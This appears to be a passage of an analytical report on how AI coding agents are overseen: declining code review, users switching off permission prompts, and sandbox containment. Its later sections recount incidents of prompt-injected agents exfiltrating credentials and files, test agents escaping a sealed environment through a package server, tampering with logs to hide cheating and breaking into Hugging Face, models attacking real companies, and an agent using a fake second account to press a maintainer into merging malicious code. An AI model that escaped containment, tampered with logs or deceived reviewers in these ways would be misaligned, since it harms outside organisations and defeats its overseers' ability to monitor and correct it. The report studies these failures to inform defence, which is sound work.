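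By June 2025, reviewers in the habituation study approved agent changes about 10 percentage points more often than human ones, yet merged agent changes from roughly the same period needed more fixes than people's changes did. Better code alone therefore doesn't easily explain the gap in approvals. But the two studies used different samples of projects, and many of the merged changes had no recorded reviewer to catch problems. The rise in approvals could also reflect steady improvement in agents that were still behind people in June.

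The study cannot show whether more review would have prevented the fixes. Across all projects, the agent changes that needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review and received slightly fewer review comments and decisions. Within a single project the pattern reversed, and a change with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. This is probably because difficult changes attract more discussion and also go wrong more often, not because review causes faults.

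The study also misses any fault that stays hidden for more than 30 days, as the shop's faulty refund check might. Half of the fixes counted within that limit came in the first week, so the study mostly captures faults that surface quickly, which are not the best test of what careful reading adds.

The agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes, and people opened 27.4%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could see who submitted each fix but not who found the problem. An agent may have found its own mistake, or a developer may have found it and told the agent to fix it.

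### Inside companies

Volunteers on public projects may have nobody to ask for a review, whereas a company can require approval before anyone merges a change. The figures companies publish about their use of AI mostly describe how much code it writes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research and industry reports, relays Google's statement that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. It also reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code. Google's statement establishes that a person still makes the decision, but not how much that person reads, because an engineer can approve a change after an hour's study or after ten seconds.

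The largest set of figures on company teams comes from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on the company's records of 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compares the two quarters in which each team used AI least with the two in which it used AI most. In the high-use quarters, teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review.

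The 31.3% figure is a relative increase, not the share of changes that go unreviewed, and that share can't be calculated without the starting level. If teams had merged 10% of changes unreviewed and that share rose by 31.3%, it would now be about 13%. If the figure instead refers to the number of unreviewed changes, the share would rise from 10% to only about 11.3%, because each developer also merged 16.2% more changes overall.

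Faros AI also reports that the median time in review grew about fivefold and that the average pull request grew by 51%. Osmani reads the figures as a sign that reviewers could not keep up, so code began to merge unread. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause, because teams that adopted AI also changed in other ways over the two years. Faros AI also published only the measures that were significantly correlated with AI use, which leaves out any that stayed the same.

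Researchers studying GitHub count pull requests opened by agents, but these are rare in company data. Faros AI found that agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests on their own initiative, although AI wrote much of the code that developers submitted. Most agent-written code in these companies is therefore submitted under a developer's name. The developer may have read it first, and a colleague who assumes so may read it less carefully.

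AI reviewers took part in 25% of pull requests in the Faros AI data, up from none in its previous report. At Anthropic, according to Osmani, the share of pull requests that received a substantive review rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its own AI reviewer. Anthropic sells that reviewer, so it has an interest in the comparison. Before the AI reviewer was introduced, about five in six pull requests at Anthropic did not get a substantive review, so colleagues were not studying every change even then.

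LinearB, another vendor of tools for measuring software teams, found that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human ones, according to Lines in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*. This suggests that companies still turn away a good deal of AI-written code. Attentive reviewers may have rejected some of these pull requests, but developers may have dropped others as experiments without asking anyone to look, since an agent makes it easy to start a change and abandon it.

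### What Claude Code's users do

People have moved away from approving commands much more clearly than from reviewing code. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of the shift, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

Users' permission settings are more informative. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

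Many of these rules are broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. A Python program can delete files or contact a website just as a shell command can, so someone who adds a Python rule to avoid having to approve a test run has in practice approved almost anything the agent might do.

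Anthropic does not say how many of the sessions without approval prompts ran inside a sandbox, so some users may have stopped approving commands without setting up any containment.

Users still intervene at other points, as the 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests. From a plan they can learn what the agent intends to do and why, which many can judge better than a line of shell code, and the plan is easy to change because the agent hasn't started the work. But reading the plan does not replace reading the result. The shop's developer could approve a sensible plan for partial refunds and still receive a validation check that accepts −50 euros.

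Anthropic found that experienced users let actions run without approval about twice as often as beginners, but interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Supervising this way can be a reasonable use of attention when an agent spends ten minutes repairing the wrong part of a program, because the user has time to notice the mistake. It offers little protection against a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second. It also depends on the user watching, which becomes harder with several agents running at once.

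Since August, auto mode has removed most approval prompts for many users, so future approval rates will cover a smaller and probably unusual set of commands. According to Anthropic, engineers at Adobe and Nuro still review the pull requests that agents finish in auto mode. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. They may have been more productive to begin with, but their colleagues have more code to read either way.

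## What developers say about reading less

GitHub's records show who commented on a change, but not how well those people understood it or why they accepted it. Researchers have to ask developers to find that out.

### A survey with an interested sponsor

In November 2026, LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser for engineering managers, released a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents.

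In many of the teams behind the 47%, the agent's review probably comes on top of a person's, since 82% in the same survey said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But the person may not take in much, as 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. A reviewer in either group could approve the shop's refund check, because its purpose is obvious and it passes its tests.

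CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and all three headline figures help its sales. Teams with a crowded queue have a reason to buy an automated reviewer, and if their agents check their own work, they have a reason to buy it from another company. The answers may still be honest, but a sponsor can influence which questions are included and which results come first. Kerner does not say how LeadDev found its respondents. The 26% also depends on the wording, because it excludes anyone who was only fairly confident.

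Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers and found that only 48% always verify AI-generated code before committing it. This figure isn't directly comparable with LeadDev's 82% because the surveys used different wording. A developer who checks nine changes in ten would count towards LeadDev's figure but not Sonar's.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them with heavy review loads. They then surveyed 2,590 others from a random sample of people who had recently commented on code there. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which, like CodeRabbit, sells coding tools, and only about 9% of the people they contacted answered. Still, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted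 coding arrived, while 22% said it had become easier, so CodeRabbit's sponsorship can't be the only explanation for the complaint.

The same survey gives less support to CodeRabbit's remedy. Developers who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't. This may be because overloaded people are more likely to turn to AI for help. Most respondents did think AI had made their reviews better and faster.

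### How a crowded queue changes the reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues tried to explain how a heavy load affects review. They sampled 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review from a collection of 38,709 and had a language model label the claims in them. The researchers then built a causal theory from those claims by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. Each link represents an effect of one factor on another, such as a higher review load reducing the depth of review.

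An invented example shows how the main factors combine. The shop's reviewer used to receive four changes a day and now receives twelve. She skims, partly to save time and partly because she is tired of reading. The agent's code is tidy, which makes skimming feel safe. When something looks odd, she can't ask the author what it was for, because no person decided that. So she approves the refund service without clearly understanding how it works.

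A month later, an agent changes how refunds appear in the accounts. To judge this change, she would first have to learn the code she skimmed before. She has even less time for that now, so she skims again. The less she understands the code, the longer a careful review takes, so she skims more and understands even less.

Her skill may also fade. Practitioners say that people learn to review by writing code and reading it closely, and she now does less of both. Her junior colleagues get shallower comments on their work, so they learn less from her and become weaker reviewers. A sandbox would not stop this, and could speed it up if it lets agents run unattended and submit more changes for the same people to read.

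According to Agarwal and colleagues, practitioners also report that reading only for purpose and design leaves them without an understanding of the code itself, however attentive they are. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards such higher-level concerns.

Practitioners disagree about three of the 67 links. Two are about how fully automated review affects code quality and security. Some say it catches real defects, including some that span several files, while others say it misses the problems that matter and raises false alarms. The third is whether formal review rules make changes wait longer. Agarwal and colleagues think this depends on the rule, because requiring a person's approval only for risky changes can shorten the wait, while requiring it for every change lengthens it.

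Even under the theory, the decline is not inevitable. Suspicion of AI-written code makes people read it more deeply, and some practitioners say that reviewing agents' work has made them better at spotting subtle bugs. Agarwal and colleagues present all this as a theory to test. Their sources include vendors and enthusiastic early adopters, and a language model may have written some of the posts.

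Newman and colleagues' survey allows a rough comparison with code review before AI. Among developers who could remember reviewing then, 47% said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said they did so less often. About half said they had less patience and focus for review. The loss of mentoring was clearer, with 62% agreeing that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring and 19% disagreeing. One interviewee complained of becoming "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

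Respondents were more divided on whether review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the codebase. 43% agreed and 38% disagreed, too small a difference to establish a trend. So the survey supports the fear of lost mentoring more strongly than the fear of lost understanding.

### What reviewers ask for before they accept a change

*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, an October 2026 study, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries how they decide on AI-written changes. They rated how likely they would be to accept various changes without further explanation, assuming each had passed its automatic tests. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

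| Kind of change (selection) | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The difference is largest for reorganised code, where the author claims that the code's behaviour hasn't changed and tests can confirm only part of that claim. Almost nobody would go ahead with security-sensitive code without an explanation, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The table probably exaggerates the effect of AI authorship, because the question about human-written changes always came first and the one about AI put more emphasis on human explanation.

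Respondents' reasons were about the person behind the change as much as the code. Of the 195 who gave a usable account of how their communication had changed, 60% described asking for evidence that the code works, such as tests or a trial run. Some (38%) complained of having to work out the missing purpose or context themselves, and 29% wanted a person to show that they understood the change and would take responsibility for it. The most common reason for putting off a review, selected by 65%, was a vague, AI-written description.

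Reviewers put less effort into a change when nobody seems to have put any into producing it. They check whether it is safe to merge and don't bother to teach. One respondent described such a change as "a document to audit rather than a collaboration to participate in".

Containment meets none of these requests. The shop's reviewer could see a complete list of the files and sites the agent could reach and still not know whether anyone had tested a negative refund, or who would repair the service if it failed.

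### Giving up reading

*Human PR Review Is Next* (Martin, 2026) starts from the rule "I will not read a line of this code". Martin concedes that this isn't safe, but accepts the risk in order to write code so quickly. Martin also argues that human review never guaranteed bug-free software, and remembers much of it being about style and egos. Martin says agents can now review and repair code repeatedly at little cost.

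Martin proposes a different safety net of tests, guardrails and monitoring. Several models review each change. Martin still writes the requirements and tries out the finished program as a customer would. Trying it out might expose the faulty refund check, but only if Martin entered a negative number.

The word "guardrails" needs the same care as "blast radius". Martin uses it for automatic checks that look for duplicated code or tests that don't really test anything. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes guardrails at the robotics company Nuro that include bans on dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. These bans limit the agent while it works, but they would not find a fault in its code. *The end of manual code review?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a forecast by the head of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, that manual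 review could disappear within two years and that developers will set guardrails for agents instead. Whether that would be safe depends on which kind of guardrail they set.

Martin therefore relies on tests and other models, not a sandbox, to find the faults a human reviewer would have looked for. Martin speaks only for "my own work" and remains responsible for it, so someone working alone has less to replace when review stops. Martin says the loss of understanding is real, and that people who value understanding will have to find another way to get it.

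### Reading according to risk

In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdraws earlier advice to review every line of generated code. Osmani now argues that an agent can do much of the reading, but that every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to release it. A team can read less when unread work is easy to check and any failure the checks miss is easy to undo. For example, a wrong refund rule is much harder to detect and undo than a wrong colour on the shop's home page.

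Containment can justify less reading because it makes mistakes easier to undo, for example when the shop caps refunds and releases new code to a few customers first. It limits the loss but doesn't find the fault, and someone still has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

Osmani discloses that he helps build a coding tool. In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), Osmani, Lunt and Wang say the team aims to minimize human review time without increasing reverts (merged changes that developers undo) or incidents. This is a sensible target for faults that people notice, but neither measure would increase if the refund service paid out wrong amounts for months without anyone noticing, or if the team gradually lost its understanding of the program.

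Choosing what to read by risk also requires people to recognise which changes are risky. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production.

Developers also disagree about who is responsible for agents' changes. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Nearly half (48%) chose the person who requested the change, and 14% chose the person who approved it. CodeRabbit holds its own engineers responsible. It releases most low-risk changes without human review but tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer releases risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews that engineer's work until their record improves.

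Some developers apply the same principle to commands. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, normally leaves them to auto mode but checks each one by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," Kunsman told Anthropic, which chose the customers it interviewed.

### Reading in order to understand

Some developers want to keep reading because of what they learn from it. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product", and so was reluctant to have a review agent do it every day. Newman and colleagues also cite Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who warn that "oversight degrades the overseer" and recommend ways to make reviewers engage critically. On that view, a person who only clicks "approve" may be losing the ability to review critically.

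*Make the change easy, then make the easy change* (Dudycz, 2026) gives a more cautious reason. Dudycz was never fond of pull requests, but cites G. K. Chesterton's rule that nobody should remove a fence before learning what it is for.

Understanding also helps people find faults, so a team can't simply hand fault-finding to a machine and treat understanding as optional. Another interviewee described an agent's repair that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team realised only after the merge. Someone who knew how people used the product was more likely to catch this than someone who only checked whether the repair worked.

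The strongest objection to review is the time it takes. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites research in which developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review, or less than three hours of a 40-hour week. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey already spent six to ten hours. Houck also reports that at Meta, the average change more than doubled in length within a year while each developer submitted 51% more changes, which implies roughly three times as much code per developer.

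Laycock suggests in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026) that teams may have been using review to solve the wrong problems. If so, they could teach juniors and discuss designs in other ways, and read less code without losing as much. But they would still have to set aside time for this teaching and discussion, which a sandbox would not replace.

### What developers can and cannot report

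Developers are the best source on their own reasons, and they can describe careful reading that leaves no comment on GitHub. They are less reliable about how common a problem is. Newman and colleagues' interviewees said they saw the same mistakes more often than before AI, but in the larger survey, 32% said this had become less common and 24% said it had become more common. Many of the interviewees were senior people with unusually heavy review loads, and some worked on old code that AI handles badly.

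Frustration and politeness can both bias developers' answers. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) wonders how much of the complaining about AI-written code is "just grumpiness". In the October study, only 12.6% of respondents said they would close a newcomer's pull request that looked like unedited AI output, although closing such requests is the most common countermeasure in projects' written policies. Respondents may have wanted to appear fair, or the projects with such policies may face far more unwanted submissions.

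A survey cannot replace measuring what share of faults reviewers catch. In the experiment with silent faults, most people who missed a fault were confident that the code was correct, so a confident answer to LeadDev's question would not have shown that the reviewer understood the change.

Loss of understanding is especially hard to report, because people often don't know what they have failed to learn. Newman and colleagues asked whether review was still useful for understanding the code, but they didn't ask whether respondents understood it. Only 8% of their sample had started reviewing after AI arrived. A direct test would be to have developers explain or repair part of their own product without an agent, and to compare teams that read their code with teams that don't.

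## Reported cases of failed containment and of harm carried by the output

In February 2026, as part of a planned security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting a task in Claude Code. The researcher sent a friendly e-mail with the instructions ready to paste. They read like ordinary set-up steps, but one was to send a file of cloud-service credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic ran the same instructions 25 times, the agent sent out the credentials 24 times.

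### Where only a boundary would have held

Other safeguards were unlikely to have prevented this. Code review would have happened only after the credentials had been sent. The colleague had already agreed to the task and would probably have approved the agent's commands too. The agent was doing what its user had asked, so comparing its actions with the user's wishes would have revealed no conflict. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. Auto mode's current rules forbid sending secrets to outsiders whatever the user says, but a model still has to recognise that a command does this.

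A limit on file or network access doesn't depend on recognising anything, but it has to be strict. Claude Code's default sandbox leaves most files readable and prompts the developer to approve each unfamiliar site, and a colleague who trusted the e-mail might well have approved this one. To be reliable here, the limit would have had to block access without prompting.

The 24 runs show how consistently the agent obeyed one set of instructions, not how often employees fall for such e-mails. When staff later discussed the text in Anthropic's chat, someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read that chat and might obey the text too. The team added a distinctive marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

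### Boundaries that opened too early or allowed too much

A boundary can also fail because it takes effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several flaws in Claude Code, three of which let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review a pull request. Claude Code read the project's settings as it started, and those settings could run a command on the developer's computer before the review had begun. Anthropic now makes Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it acts on such settings.

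Files got out of Claude Cowork, a desktop product that runs code in a virtual machine, even though its boundary was in place from the start. Anthropic writes, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own address, because the product can't work without it. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's shared folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination address was on the allowlist.

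Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but it now treats each entry as permission to use every function at that address. Cowork needed Anthropic's own address only so the agent could consult the model, but the address also let the agent store files in any customer's account. The site that hosts the online shop's code carries the same risk, because an agent could leak a key by publishing a new project or posting a comment there.

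Anthropic fixed the fault by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy forwards requests to Anthropic's address only if they carry the credential issued for that session. Anthropic's servers could not have made this check, because a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. The fix protects only that address, so a company that adds more sites to the list of allowed sites has to work out what an agent could do at each of them.

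### What security staff can't see

Cowork's virtual machine also prevents a company's security software from monitoring what happens inside it. The software detects only a single running program. Administrators have to rely on event logs they fetch afterwards, so they may learn of a theft hours after it happened.

Even complete logs may not reveal data theft. Anthropic warns that when hidden instructions lead an agent to send data through a permitted route, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. An administrator reading the record of the Cowork upload would have seen Anthropic's product contacting Anthropic, and would have needed to know whose account received the files to spot the theft.

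A sealed environment reduces the damage an agent can do, but it also makes any damage the agent still does harder to notice. If the team has also stopped approving commands, nobody may be watching the run.

### How OpenAI's models left a sealed test

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI found no sign that they had any goal beyond solving the test.

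The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software packages through an internal server that fetched them. The shop has a similar arrangement, in which the agent may contact the site that supplies libraries and little else. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the server. In the Cowork case, the weak part was a proxy that Anthropic had written itself, and Anthropic advises others to be wary of home-made components. OpenAI's package server was a third-party product, so buying software instead of writing it is not enough to ensure containment.

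OpenAI's later technical report traces the trouble back to May.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other notes on the package server, then used it to reach the internet | One team saw some notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
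| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took it offline, closed the known holes and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Found another hole, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Gained further control inside OpenAI's research systems | An alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code collections. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days after that, OpenAI found evidence that the intruder might be its own test.

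Hugging Face noticed the break-in first because it had a language model sorting its security logs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a combination of signals picked out by the model revealed the break-in. The company then had other agents work through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands, so it used a model it could run on its own machines.

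At OpenAI, people examined the alert of 27 June and connected it to the test. They saw the agents using the server in ways it wasn't meant for, but judged that the test could continue. Eleven days later, the agents escaped again and reached Hugging Face. The monitoring had worked, but people misjudged what it found. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals. It also calculates that a monitor it has since installed would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made this calculation already knowing what to look for.

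Records are useful only if the agent can't alter them. An outside inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents had tried to tamper with logs to hide their cheating from the test's scoring program. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors and graders rely on.

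### Six runs among 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that they involved six runs and three outside organisations. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by publication had not detected the activity either.

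Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the company running the tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction saying that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape". For the organisations concerned, the result was much the same as if they had. A boundary that people wrongly believe is closed may be more dangerous than one they know is open, because they take fewer precautions.

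In the first incident, a made-up target company had the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In another incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

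In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, expecting a fictional company to install it. In the hour or so that the package was available, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them. The hidden code sent out that company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. The model needed internet access to publish the package, so a closed boundary would have prevented the incident. Once the package was public, its code ran on other people's machines with whatever access was available there, as the shop's refund code does after a merge.

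Anthropic found these incidents because it had kept the records and had a reason to search them. People notice a deleted folder or a crashed server without searching records, but an agent that reaches a system it shouldn't and then finishes its task may leave no sign except the record of the run. A team that stops approving each command can still find such failures if a person or a program reads these records. If neither does, the team may go on believing that its boundary has held.

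### One layer, then several

A month later, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had "been largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally examined only a sample of the records afterwards. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. By the end of August, it also blamed the models for explaining away signs that their targets were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

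Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside organisations, and briefly paused its own, while it added more safeguards. A classifier now monitors these tests. If a model tries to leave the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk tests to more strongly isolated environments and uses its own models to look for weaknesses in the isolation. Before a test, the organisation running it should check that the environment is closed and that the task can be solved. The instructions should tell the model not to use the internet rather than say that there is no internet access, which may be false.

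Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox. It did find several mistakes in how people had set up sandboxes, and models had used them, though without harming any outside system. Somebody therefore still has to check how a sandbox is set up.

OpenAI made similar changes, with two independent layers of network limits around high-risk work and monitors that can summon staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This reverses the choice on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI had also committed to a two-week pause in one kind of training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

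All of these layers still need people to answer alerts, and people dismiss alerts much as they approve permission prompts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### How far these tests apply to ordinary coding

All of these incidents came from tests in which the companies asked models to break into systems and switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. A developer who asks for a refund feature doesn't ask the model to break into anything or switch off its safeguards. Both companies argue that the safeguards in their products would have stopped or flagged the worst of this behavior. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models attacked systems outside the task less than 1% as often when they ran with the software and standing instructions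 of its Codex product. However, OpenAI ran these experiments on its own product, after the incidents.

One of the earliest signs at OpenAI came from a spreadsheet task rather than a hacking test. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to do it and eventually tried to get through the package server, but failed. Impossible tasks also mattered later. Of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes.

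Developers also set impossible tasks by accident, and a tight sandbox makes this more likely, as happened with the jobs that needed an upload in Singh and Srinivasa's trials. Most agents presumably then give up or ask for help, but a persistent one may start testing the sandbox's boundary. A team that contains its agents should therefore tell them what to do when they get stuck, and look at the runs where they got stuck.

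### Malicious changes that people did read

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in the same month. Its agents were also trying to solve a hacking challenge, but AISI had deliberately given them internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, but the sandbox did little to protect anyone outside AISI.

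In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted a pull request containing hidden malicious code to a public project. A volunteer named Demir, who was looking for projects to help, spotted the code and posted a warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless, then created a second account in the name of a German engineer and used it to back up its claim and press the maintainer to accept the change. Demir said the counterarguments "made me second-guess", but the maintainer refused the change. Carrier Management (2026) carries Demir's account, given to Reuters.

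This is the clearest reported example of people stopping harmful agent output by reading it. Containment also helped, because a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. But AISI warns that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

In May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, told its developers that someone's agent had been closing bug reports and submitting fixes. On Fedora's mailing list, he described an incorrect fix to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. A maintainer objected, and the agent answered each objection with another plausible justification until the maintainer merged the change. It's FOSS reports that the Anaconda team later reversed it, but two related changes had already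 gone out in a release. The owner of the account the agent used said that someone had stolen the password. Williamson was not sure he could believe this, but he found nothing plainly malicious in the changes.

A member of the Anaconda team wrote that they had spent a lot of time reviewing what looked like the work of an eager newcomer. In the experiments with planted faults, participants read code without an author arguing back, whereas an agent can keep replying long after a volunteer has run out of patience. If agents often argue like this, reviewers at work may let more faults through than the experiments suggest, even when they notice something wrong.

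### The backdoor in xz Utils

The same developer compared the agent's behaviour to the early stages of the attack on xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In that attack, a human contributor using the name Jia Tan helped with the project for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, the contributor added a backdoor that could have let an attacker into computers through their remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long.

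Review had little chance of catching this. The attacker hid part of the code in test files that can't be read as text, and put another part only in the packaged release, where colleagues following changes to the project wouldn't see it. The person submitting the code was also trusted to approve it. Freund did find the backdoor by reading code, but he was looking for the cause of slow logins. A backdoor that caused no delay might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

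A sandbox around Jia Tan's computer would have made no difference, since nothing harmful happened there. Staged release did help, because when Freund raised the alarm, the altered versions had reached mostly test and development editions of Linux and few of the stable editions that companies run. If he had noticed the login delay a few months later, the backdoor could have been on a great many servers.

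### Looking for unread code that did damage

The clearest evidence on whether unread code is dangerous would be a case in which an agent introduced a fault during ordinary work, nobody read the code before release, and the fault caused measurable damage. Solid public examples from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, and the two best-known candidates each lack one of these elements.

Moonwell is a blockchain lending service. Customers borrow against cryptocurrency they have deposited, and if the deposit loses too much value, others can repay the loan and take the deposit. In early 2026, a change to Moonwell's price source caused it to value the token cbETH at $1.12. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* gives the market price as about $2,200. People and automated traders rushed to take the deposits, leaving Moonwell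 with about $1.8 million in debts that nobody would repay. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that the change listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author.

An AI model had helped to write a harmful change, and the damage is well documented, but the change had been reviewed. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, GitHub's automated reviewer examined all four files and left four comments, a person reviewed the change, and 99.1% of the votes cast by Moonwell's community were in favour. Rekt is a site that writes colourfully about such losses, so the details deserve some caution. If the account is right, both automated and human review failed to stop the change.

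The extent of the AI's contribution is also uncertain. A security auditor first blamed Claude, then conceded that experienced developers could have made the same mistake. Moonwell had already lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025 after mispricing a different asset. A program enforcing a written rule against sudden 99% price drops would have been a better safeguard than either reader, because it would have rejected the new figure whoever wrote the change. Correcting the price source took five days because it required a vote and a waiting period, and traders kept taking deposits in the meantime.

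Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, comes closer to a case of unread code. Its founder announced, "I didn't write a single line of code". *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a key in the code sent to every visitor's browser. The key let anyone read and change the entire live database. A reviewer who knew what such a key gave access to would have had a good chance of noticing it.

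The founder's statement doesn't establish whether anyone read the code, since a person can read code without having written it. The researchers found an exposed database, which is a serious danger but does not prove that anyone had used it to do harm. A sandbox around the agent that built Moltbook would have protected the founder's computer, but it would not have stopped the finished site from exposing its database to the public.

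The malicious package from Anthropic's tests caused damage, and at least one company ran it automatically. The case is good evidence of what can happen when computers run strangers' code unexamined. But because the package's author was in a hacking test and meant the code to do harm, it is poor evidence of what happens when a company merges its own agent's work without reading it.

The lack of a documented case offers little reassurance. To establish one, a company would have to know that an agent wrote the faulty code and that nobody read it, trace the damage back to that code, and publish the findings. The first two are hard to establish when developers commit agents' code under their own names and reading code without commenting leaves no record.

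### Why incidents can't be turned into rates

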